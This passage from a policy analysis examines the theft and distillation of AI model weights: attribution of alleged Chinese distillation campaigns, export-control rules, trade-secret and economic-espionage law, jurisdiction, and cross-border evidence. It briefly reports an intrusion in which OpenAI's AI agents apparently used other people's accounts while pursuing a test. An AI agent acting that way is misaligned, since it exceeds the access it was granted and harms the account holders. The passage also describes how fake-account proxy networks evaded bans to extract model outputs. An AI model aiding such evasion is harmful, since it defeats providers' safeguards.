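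In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each said that others had used their models in this way without permission. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese laboratories, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 667 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a company that examined accounts one at a time might not have noticed anything unusual.

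Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Just Security sets out the pattern it described:

- Commercial proxy services, which pass on requests for other people, ran large networks of false accounts.
- One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic.
- New accounts appeared within hours when Anthropic banned the old ones.
- The companies wanted different things. DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for training, Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and the use of software tools, and MiniMax sent over 13 million requests aimed mainly at coding.

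This is good evidence that somebody was systematically collecting training data, but weaker evidence of who, since many developers want examples of good coding. The proxy service's customer list would be much better evidence, but the service's operator has every reason to keep it from investigators.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a campaign of 28.8 million queries, 1.8 times the combined February total for the other three companies. A large number of queries shows the scale of a campaign but doesn't make the identification more certain. If investigators have attributed a proxy network to the wrong company, they will also wrongly attribute every query that passed through it.

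### The advisory of 8 September

The US government had already taken up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities. In the passage Lawfare quotes, the memo described the entities as "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed", which implies a sponsor, whereas the memo's phrase gives a location.

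On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" that extracted billions of tokens from American models (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that such campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

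The advisory is more specific than the White House memo. The agencies list which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also describe suspicious account behaviour so that other AI providers can search their own records for it, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). A provider that finds such behaviour has probably found a distillation account, but must still work out whose it is.

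The agencies were more cautious about the sponsor. Defense One and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) both report that the agencies judged the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. If "likely" has its usual meaning in American intelligence writing, the agencies saw a 20–45% chance that the government was not aware. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than direction, because a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it, paid for it or received the results. Whether knowledge alone makes a state responsible is a separate legal question.

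Some of this caution disappeared as others repeated the accusation. Defense One's headline attributes the attempt to steal the secrets to China itself, although the advisory names companies. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the distillation as "industrial-scale theft". Anyone counting model thefts from the titles in that database could include a case in which no weights were taken.

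Developers also regularly use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the three agencies accept that it is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. An accuser therefore has to prove both the distillation and a breach of the provider's terms, such as the use of false accounts.

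Chinese critics question the American motive. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has extended long-standing claims about stolen intellectual property to distillation and is preparing export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms. It cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told its diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments. This argument about motive does not settle whether the companies did what the agencies describe.

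### What outsiders could check

The two cases produced answers of very different quality.

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | Distillation campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | OpenAI's research systems, working through other services | Proxy networks |
| Which account or person? | Other people's accounts, with AI agents using them | Thousands of false accounts |
| Which organisation? | OpenAI, which admitted it | Six companies, according to US agencies |
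| Which sponsor? | None alleged | Chinese government likely aware, according to US agencies |

Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the organisation responsible, each had records of the incident and compared them. Outsiders have not seen all of those records, but they have a detailed account from each company and know which items matched. If OpenAI had invented part of its story, Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

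Almost all the public evidence about the distillation campaigns comes from the accusers. The American companies hold the account records, and the agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. The accused companies could disclose how they obtained their training data, but a company that had used false accounts would be unlikely to do so.

Outsiders also can't settle the matter by examining the Chinese models. Several of the companies publish their weights, but a test such as the one by Zhu and colleagues does not detect distillation. Answers similar to Claude's are only a hint, because a model may have picked up Claude's phrasing from replies that people posted online.

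A secret theft of weights by a foreign state would probably look more like the distillation cases. The owner would have its own logs, the thief would deny everything, and any evidence about the sponsor would come from an intelligence agency. Unlike in those cases, if the stolen model ever turned up, an independent examiner could use a fingerprint test to tie the copy to its source.

### Naming early or naming with proof

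An early public accusation lets other potential victims block the same accounts and preserve their own logs before the normal deletion date. It may also interrupt the attack. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's publication, and that a Chinese military group stopped its activity for 41 days after the security company Mandiant exposed it.

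Those effects can occur even when the name is wrong or nobody is named. Kaspersky published reports on two other spying operations without identifying even a suspected country, and both operations disappeared. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July named nobody, but it described the attack so that other companies could check their own records, and four days later one of them found a match.

Naming the wrong culprit can do serious harm. A wrongly accused company may lose customers, and a government may retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with the theft. A later correction rarely reaches as many people as the accusation did. Rid and Buchanan point out that the quality of attribution depends on the time available, and that political events can move faster than the investigation.

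But an accuser who waits for complete proof may never make the accusation, because hosting companies delete old records and a capable intelligence service will try to leave few traces. Publishing proof can also reveal how an agency obtained it, and the agency may then lose an informant or access to an intercepted line. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* observes that governments often withhold the intelligence behind their claims, which leaves persistent doubts about those claims.

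A government can publish some of its evidence without publishing all of it. The 2014 US indictment of Chinese military officers named the victims, described the stolen data and said when the intruders took it, but it contained little of the evidence that identified the officers. Rid and Buchanan think that even these details strengthened the government's credibility. They contrast the indictment with a 2012 speech by the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, who only hinted that Iran was behind an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco.

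An accuser may also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it named. The White House memo appeared while President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing, so the accusation could have served as leverage, although Axios thought it might also complicate the trip. A government that wants a trade agreement can have just as strong a motive to keep quiet about a true finding. These interests are good reasons to want evidence from someone who doesn't share them, though they don't make an accusation false.

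OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence of who was responsible for the event than of why it happened. It carries more weight because it risked harming the company, which was preparing for a possible share sale and later received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Even so, OpenAI had little to gain from silence once Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI also had an interest in how people understood the event, and an account of models pursuing a test too eagerly is less damaging than one of negligence.

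The owner of stolen weights should publish the technical signs of the attack as soon as doing so won't help the thief, and say that it doesn't yet know who was responsible. It should name an organisation only after someone with separate records, such as a hosting company or another victim, has confirmed the connection. A government that names a sponsor should say whether it is accusing the sponsor of knowing about the theft, paying for it or ordering it, and how confident it is of each claim.

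## When a transfer of weights counts as crossing a border

Even after tracing stolen weights to a person and a server, investigators can't tell from network addresses alone whether the theft counts as crossing a border in law. Under US rules, an engineer in California can export technology to India by showing it to an Indian colleague in the same office, while a company that sends an encrypted copy to Ireland may not have exported anything. Whether a transfer counts depends on who can read the file, who holds the key, where the copy is stored and which rules were in force that day.

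A theft of model weights can break export law without breaking trade-secret law, and vice versa. Export law determines whether somebody needed the government's permission to pass the weights on. Trade-secret law makes it a crime to steal them, and the penalty depends partly on whom the thief meant to benefit.

### Exports and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main American system of export controls. Its *Part 734* defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, and is called a deemed export. The rules treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

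An engineer born in China who became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. Permission to open a file is not itself a release, so a log that records only who had access can't prove a deemed export, but an entry showing that the person opened the file might.

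It is unclear how these definitions apply to weights. Deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A company could argue that weights are closer to object code than to technology, and that an engineer who reads through them learns almost nothing. BIS could reply that technology includes the information someone needs to use a product, and that nobody can use a model without its weights. BIS placed weights in a technology category in January 2025 but has since abolished that category.

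To find a violation, an investigator has to go through four questions:

1. Do the rules cover the item? They cover American items anywhere in the world, but not published ones.
2. Did an export, a deemed export or a similar event take place?
3. Did that event need a licence, given the item, the destination and the recipient?
4. Did anyone have the licence?

Many exports need no licence, so proof that weights left the country settles only the second question.

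### Encrypted copies and their keys

Under section 734.18 of the rules, sending technology or software abroad, or storing it there, is not an export if four conditions hold:

- The material is unclassified.
- Encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

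Data that only passes through an embargoed country while travelling over the internet does not count as stored there. The sender and the recipient can also be the same company, so a Californian developer can keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without this counting as an export.

But many cloud services encrypt stored files and keep the keys themselves, so they don't meet the second condition. The exclusion is also of little use for an inference server abroad, because the server has to decrypt the weights.

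Under section 734.19, a person who needs authorisation to transfer a technology needs comparable authorisation to transfer its "access information", such as a decryption key or password, if they know that this will lead to an unauthorised release. In these rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that such a release will occur. Section 734.15 covers people who use a key to release technology to themselves.

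Read literally, these provisions might not treat a thief's transfer of encrypted weights as an export, because the exclusion doesn't depend on whether the sender had any right to the file. On that reading, if an intruder encrypted a stolen terabyte and sent it from California to an accomplice in Germany, the violation would come when the accomplice received the key, perhaps weeks later. The key is too small to stand out in a count of outbound data, and the owner's key system would have no record of it because the thief created it.

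### Category 4E091

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for many exports of advanced chips and created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. A closed model could therefore drop out of the category if another company released a more powerful open-weight model.

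The rule also covered weights in this category that a data centre outside the United States produced using controlled American chips, wherever the weights were going. Fine-tuned and compressed versions still counted. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud companies about helping customers from outside a list of approved countries train such a model. Because weights are digital, BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would export them without a licence.

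Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. The press release did not repeal the rule, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took up the matter a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) describes the rule as still legally in effect, although officials had been told not to enforce it.

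The formal withdrawal of the old rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had ever enforced the old rule. The new rule removes both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

For 18 months, the United States had a control on weights, but officials had orders to ignore it. An investigator examining a transfer from that period needs its exact date. A prosecution seems unlikely, though, because the government had publicly promised not to enforce the rule.

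### The Fable and Mythos letter

On 12 June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, the Commerce Department imposed a different restriction by letter. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

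The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June in a letter that explicitly covered deemed exports (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that the government had spent the intervening two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests.

The letter was unusual because customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a provider exports anything by answering a prompt. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity falls outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

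*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) described the letter as the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. That is true only if one disregards 4E091, which had formally covered weights since January 2025. In practice, the letter affected access to a service.

The episode shows that the department can impose a licence requirement on one company's named models in an afternoon. An investigator therefore can't rely on the published list of controlled items, and has to ask the owner whether it had received a letter imposing such a requirement before the transfer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Records of users' nationality would also help investigators prove or rule out a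 deemed export of weights.

### US export rules in December 2026

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no longer have a category for model weights. Unpublished weights from the United States can still fall under the general rules if they count as technology or software. Items on no specific list are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country, to a person or company on a government blacklist, or to a forbidden use such as making weapons of mass destruction.

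Who receives the weights can matter more than where they go. The Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese developer Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Sending weights to a blacklisted company could require a licence even if sending them to another company in the same city would not.

A chip licence may also restrict what its holder does with weights. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China would be denied. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the licence conditions include limits on model-weight transfers by cloud services. A company could therefore breach its chip licence by transferring weights that don't need a licence themselves.

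The bills closest to passing in early December 2026 are about hardware. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. All three target China's access to advanced chips or the machines that make them. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The FRONTIER Act does cover weights, but it would require reports of stolen weights rather than licences for transferring them.

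Democrats take control of both houses in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan pressure for stricter controls, but again on chips rather than weights. A new control on weights looks more likely to come from another letter than from Congress.

### Renting chips is a separate matter

The rule that abolished 4E091 also created a control that is easy to confuse with it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

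The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to train its own model is over the limit even if no American weights are involved, but a thief who copies an American model onto a few machines in China does not trigger the rule.

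BIS can also treat chips as transferred when they haven't moved. If a data centre in Thailand starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, the change counts as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips and needs a licence. The data centre's operator may be responsible even if it didn't import the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

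A record of weights going from a data centre's customer to China could still help to prove an offence involving chips. Holland & Knight point out that BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company even if the customer is from another country, as long as the customer trains models for that company or supplies models to it.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale note that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

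### How the EU and China draw the line

The European Union's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It treats the EU as one territory, so sending listed technology electronically from Frankfurt to Paris is generally not an export. Sending it electronically to London is an export, and so is making it available online to somebody there. The regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export and no express exclusion for encrypted files.

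The EU's control list, which the Commission updated in September 2025, has no category for model weights. A national authority can still require a licence for an unlisted item, for example if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

US export rules still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so the same event can count as crossing a border under US rules but not under the EU regulation. If an Indian engineer at a company in Paris opens weights that came from California, the EU regulation does not treat this as an export. US rules treat it as a deemed re-export from France to India if the weights count as technology, although exceptions cover many employees of authorised companies.

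China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence, whether the transfer is through a sale, an investment or technical cooperation. In 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations and several kinds of AI interface, including speech recognition. Neither that revision nor the one in July 2025 created an entry specifically for model weights, so a developer would have to work out whether its model falls under one of the AI entries.

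China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers the transfer of controlled items out of the country. It also covers Chinese citizens or organisations providing those items to foreign ones, even if nothing leaves China. This second rule is close to the American idea of a deemed export.

### When theft becomes economic espionage

Model weights can qualify as a trade secret under US law if they are valuable because others don't have them and the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Access controls and logs help to prove that the owner took such measures. Unlike copyright law, trade-secret law doesn't require a human author, so weights can qualify even though a training run produced them.

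The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, which are sections 1831 and 1832 of title 18 of the United States Code.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Intent or knowledge that the owner will be harmed | Not required | Required |
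| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is more | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is more |

The secret's value includes the research costs that the organisation avoided. For a stolen model that cost $200 million to train, the fine could reach at least $600 million under either section.

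Neither section depends on where the file goes. A thief who hands weights to a foreign diplomat in Washington has committed economic espionage, even if the file never leaves the city. Sending them to a private competitor in Germany is ordinary trade-secret theft. A company abroad counts as part of a foreign government if that government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it.

The prosecution has to prove what the thief intended or knew, but not that the foreign government ordered the theft, paid for it or knew about it. A conviction under section 1831 can therefore be easier to obtain than firm evidence of a state sponsor, and does not by itself show that there was one.

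### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows how both charges can arise from the same files, although the case did not involve model weights. According to the Justice Department, the stolen secrets concerned the infrastructure on which Google trains and runs its models, including the design of its own AI chips, its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card.

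A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with 14 counts, charging him with both economic espionage and theft for each of seven categories of secrets. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14. Prosecutors didn't charge him with an export offence.

Much of the evidence came from ordinary company records. From May 2022, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The indictment says this helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work.

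Google discovered the earlier uploads that month, about 19 months after the first one. It searched Ding's network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. The uploads came to more than 2,000 pages, which at 3 kilobytes a page is about 6 megabytes of plain text, too little for any alarm based on volume to catch.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors needed evidence of who was meant to benefit, which Google's logs could not provide. They used Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two bodies controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. In a case about weights, investigators would need similar evidence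 from outside the access records.

### Five scenarios

Suppose a company in California owns unpublished weights that count as technology under US export rules. The table shows whether each event counts as crossing a border under those rules.

| Event | Was a border crossed? | Rule | Log entry that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen in Texas steals the weights and keeps them there | No | 734.18(a)(2), transfers between people in the US who are not foreign persons | Copying log with the destination account, plus the location of the storage |
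| A thief sends the weights to China through a rented server in the Netherlands | Yes, into China | 734.13(c), transit | Outbound traffic log, plus the Dutch host's record of the onward transfer |
| The company lets an Indian engineer on a temporary visa open the weights in California | Yes, into India | 734.13(a)(2) and (b), deemed export | Storage log showing the read, plus the engineer's nationality and residency on that date |
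| The company stores an encrypted backup in Ireland and keeps the key at home | No | 734.18(a)(5), encryption | Copying log with the storage region and encryption settings, plus a key log showing no release abroad |
| An employee later sends the key for that backup to an outsider in Ireland | Yes, if the employee knows it will cause an unauthorised release | 734.19(a), access information | Key-release log with the recipient, plus messages that show what the employee knew |

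A crossing does not by itself break export law. In December 2026 the transfers to India and Ireland would probably need no licence, and the transfer to China might need one only because of the recipient or the intended use. If the weights need no licence, neither does the key. The first two events are still crimes under section 1832, or under section 1831 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

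Small changes in the facts can also change the answers. If the thief in Texas gives the weights to a foreign accomplice who is there on a visa, a deemed export may have taken place even though the file stays in the state. If the thief in the second case leaves the file on the Dutch server for six months while looking for a buyer, the theft looks more like an export to the Netherlands followed by a re-export to China. The owner's log would show the same Dutch address however long the file stayed there, and getting the host's records may require help from the Dutch authorities.

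The backup's storage region is the weak point, because the owner usually knows it only from the cloud provider's settings. If the provider copied the encrypted file to a data centre in China without telling the owner, the owner could argue that it had not intentionally stored anything there. To support that argument, the owner would need a dated record of the settings it had chosen. A record made after the copy was discovered would be much less convincing.

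## Which country can investigate, and when a state is answerable

Rules separate from export law decide which country's police may investigate a theft of weights and whether a foreign government has to answer for it. Several countries can usually claim jurisdiction over the same theft, and the one that wants to prosecute often has to ask another for the logs.

### One theft, six claims

Criminal law is usually territorial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023). If an act starts in one country and finishes in another, both can claim jurisdiction. Countries also claim jurisdiction over acts abroad that have serious effects at home, and over crimes that their own citizens commit anywhere. Some also claim it when the victim is one of their citizens or companies, or when the act threatens national security.

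Suppose a company in California stores a copy of its weights on a server in Ireland. A Polish citizen living in Thailand breaks in, sends the file through a rented server in the Netherlands and sells it to a company in the United Arab Emirates.

| Country | Ground for its claim | Evidence likely to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | The copying took place there | Storage and network logs |
| Thailand | The thief acted from there | The thief's computer and internet records |
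| Netherlands | The file passed through | The host's record of the onward transfer |
| United Arab Emirates | The buyer received the file there | The buyer's machines and payments |
| Poland | The thief's citizenship | Perhaps bank records |
| United States | Effects on the owner, and the owner's nationality | The owner's access and key records |

No general rule ranks these claims. The governments negotiate, and the one that can arrest the suspect has the advantage.

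A country's right to apply its law to an event abroad doesn't allow it to send police there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) allowed Turkey to try an officer of a French ship over a collision on the high seas that killed eight people from a Turkish ship. The court also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. American agents who want the Dutch host's records therefore need either Dutch cooperation or a company that American courts can order to hand them over.

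### How far US trade-secret law reaches

Section 1837 of title 18 sets the reach of both American trade-secret offences. According to the US Department of Justice's *Extraterritoriality*, they cover conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The trade secret owner's nationality alone does not extend the offences to conduct abroad.

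In the invented theft, the thief is Polish and the file was in Ireland, so US prosecutors would have to find an act that took place in the United States. A request to the company's key system in California might qualify, and the key log would then help to prove jurisdiction as well as theft. Prosecutors could also use the main US hacking statute, which covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce.

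The leading case on section 1837 is about two-way radios. Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer, hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, two of whom downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents. Hytera then copied Motorola's source code, including its minor errors, into its own radios and sold them around the world.

In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld $407.4 million in trade-secret damages, made up of $135.8 million for Hytera's profits and twice that amount as punishment. Engineers had taken the files in Malaysia years before the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allowed trade-secret owners to sue in federal court. But Hytera later marketed the resulting radios at American trade shows, and the court treated this as use of the secrets in the United States.

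Hytera's marketing in the United States was enough for damages to cover its worldwide sales. Under the ruling, the act in the United States doesn't have to be a complete theft, and the owner doesn't have to show that it caused any particular foreign sale. A foreign company that stole weights and then advertised the model to American customers could face worldwide damages on the same reasoning.

Clifner (2026) argues in *Hyter-ritoriality* that the court went too far. By Hytera's own account, at least 80% of the award came from foreign sales, and under the ruling a single email that touches the United States might expose a foreign company to worldwide liability. Clifner would read "offense" to mean only the improper acquisition of the secret. Foreign conduct would then count only if some step towards acquiring the secret took place in the United States. The Transnational Litigation Blog's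 *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) also found the ruling inconsistent with the Supreme Court's caution about applying US law abroad.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal in February 2025, according to the docket for *Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. v. Motorola Solutions, Inc* (2025). The lower court's ruling therefore stands, but it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A developer that sued in California might get a different ruling.

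Motorola did worse on its copyright claim because of a gap in its records. US copyright law covers foreign sales only if they follow from an infringement inside the country. Motorola kept its code on a main server in Illinois and on identical copies of that server in countries including Malaysia and China, and its expert admitted that no evidence showed which server the engineers had used. The court disallowed damages for all foreign sales and expected the $136.3 million copyright award to fall to perhaps a tenth of that. Even a good log might not have changed the result, since two other appeals courts have refused to count a download from an American server to a computer abroad as infringement inside the country.

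A developer that stores identical weights in five regions could have the same gap. Each log entry for a read should therefore name the physical server and its country, because a read from an American server could be the domestic act that section 1837 requires.

Motorola also struggled to enforce its victory abroad. The High Court in London refused to enforce even the interest and legal fees, because the American court had multiplied the compensation and a British statute bars the enforcement of such judgments. Hytera had meanwhile brought its own case in Shenzhen and pursued it in violation of an American court order.

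In the criminal case, Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and in March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million (US Department of Justice, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors had charged seven employees in 2021. One pleaded guilty, and arrest warrants are out for the other six. A warrant for a Chinese citizen can stay open indefinitely, because Chinese law forbids the government to extradite its citizens.

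### Getting logs from another country

An owner can give its own logs to the police if privacy law and its contracts allow it. Investigators need to use a formal procedure to get records that belong to somebody else, such as the Dutch host's list of connections.

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence. An American prosecutor sends the request through the Justice Department to the Dutch authorities, who check it against Dutch law, obtain an order if they need one, collect the records and send them back. When the European Commission proposed faster rules in 2018, it put the average wait at ten months. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that requests normally took six to 24 months. Both figures are old, so they are only a rough guide to current waits.

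Many logs don't last that long. Amazon's CloudTrail shows 90 days of administrative events by default and doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns this on. Google Cloud keeps most logs for 30 days by default. Customers can pay to keep logs longer, but a thief who rents a server has no reason to do so.

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime in force since 2004, lets investigators have data in another country preserved before they formally request it. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point, where police abroad can ask for an order to preserve data for at least 60 days, which gives them time to send the formal request. Once the request arrives, the data must be preserved until the authorities decide on it.

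The convention had 81 members in 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Kazakhstan ratified it in October 2026, according to Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026). The United States is a member, but China and Russia are not. A 2018 Chinese law also forbids companies to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval, so a Chinese host needs that approval before it can give evidence in response to a foreign prosecutor's letter.

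The US CLOUD Act of 2018 avoids the treaty route in two ways. An American court can order a provider under its jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If the thief had rented the Dutch server from Amazon, American investigators could seek a court order for Amazon to hand over the server's data. The Act also allows agreements, such as those with Britain and Australia, under which foreign police send orders directly to American providers in serious cases.

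Inside the European Union, a similar shortcut has existed since 18 August 2026, when the e-Evidence Regulation began to apply everywhere except Denmark. Authorities in one member state can send an order straight to a provider's contact point in another, Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* explains, but only for data that the provider has already stored. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* gives the deadlines:

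- The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency.
- A preservation order lasts up to 60 days, with a possible extension of 30.

An emergency means an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure, so most weight thefts would fall under the 10-day limit. Where the data is stored is not decisive, and a provider that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

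A directive accompanying the regulation requires each provider to name a representative or establishment in the EU to receive orders (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). In March the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported full transposition of the directive into national law (ComplexDiscovery, *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*, 2026). On the day the regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. American prosecutors can't issue these orders, but they could ask Irish police, who have their own claim to jurisdiction over the hypothetical theft, to open a case and send one to the Dutch host.

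The newest treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It provides for urgent preservation requests and a 24-hour network similar to the Budapest Convention's, and both China and Russia have signed it. But it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. According to the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, it had three by July 2026, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) still reported three in November, though the number of signatories had risen from 79 to 95.

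Russia plans to submit the UN Cybercrime Convention to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* (2026). The United States did not sign it in Hanoi and said it was still reviewing the text, The Record reported. Governments have also not agreed on rules of procedure for the members' meetings (Anjum and Abdalla, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, 2026). China has already proposed a protocol that would add intellectual property offences. A UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate one, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

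To compare these times with log retention, suppose the invented theft happens on 1 March 2027, the owner discovers it on 15 April, and investigators act on 20 April. The Dutch host deletes logs after 90 days, so the crucial entry will disappear on 30 May.

| Route | Records arrive | Does the log survive? |
|---|---|---|
| EU production order | By 30 April 2027 | Yes |
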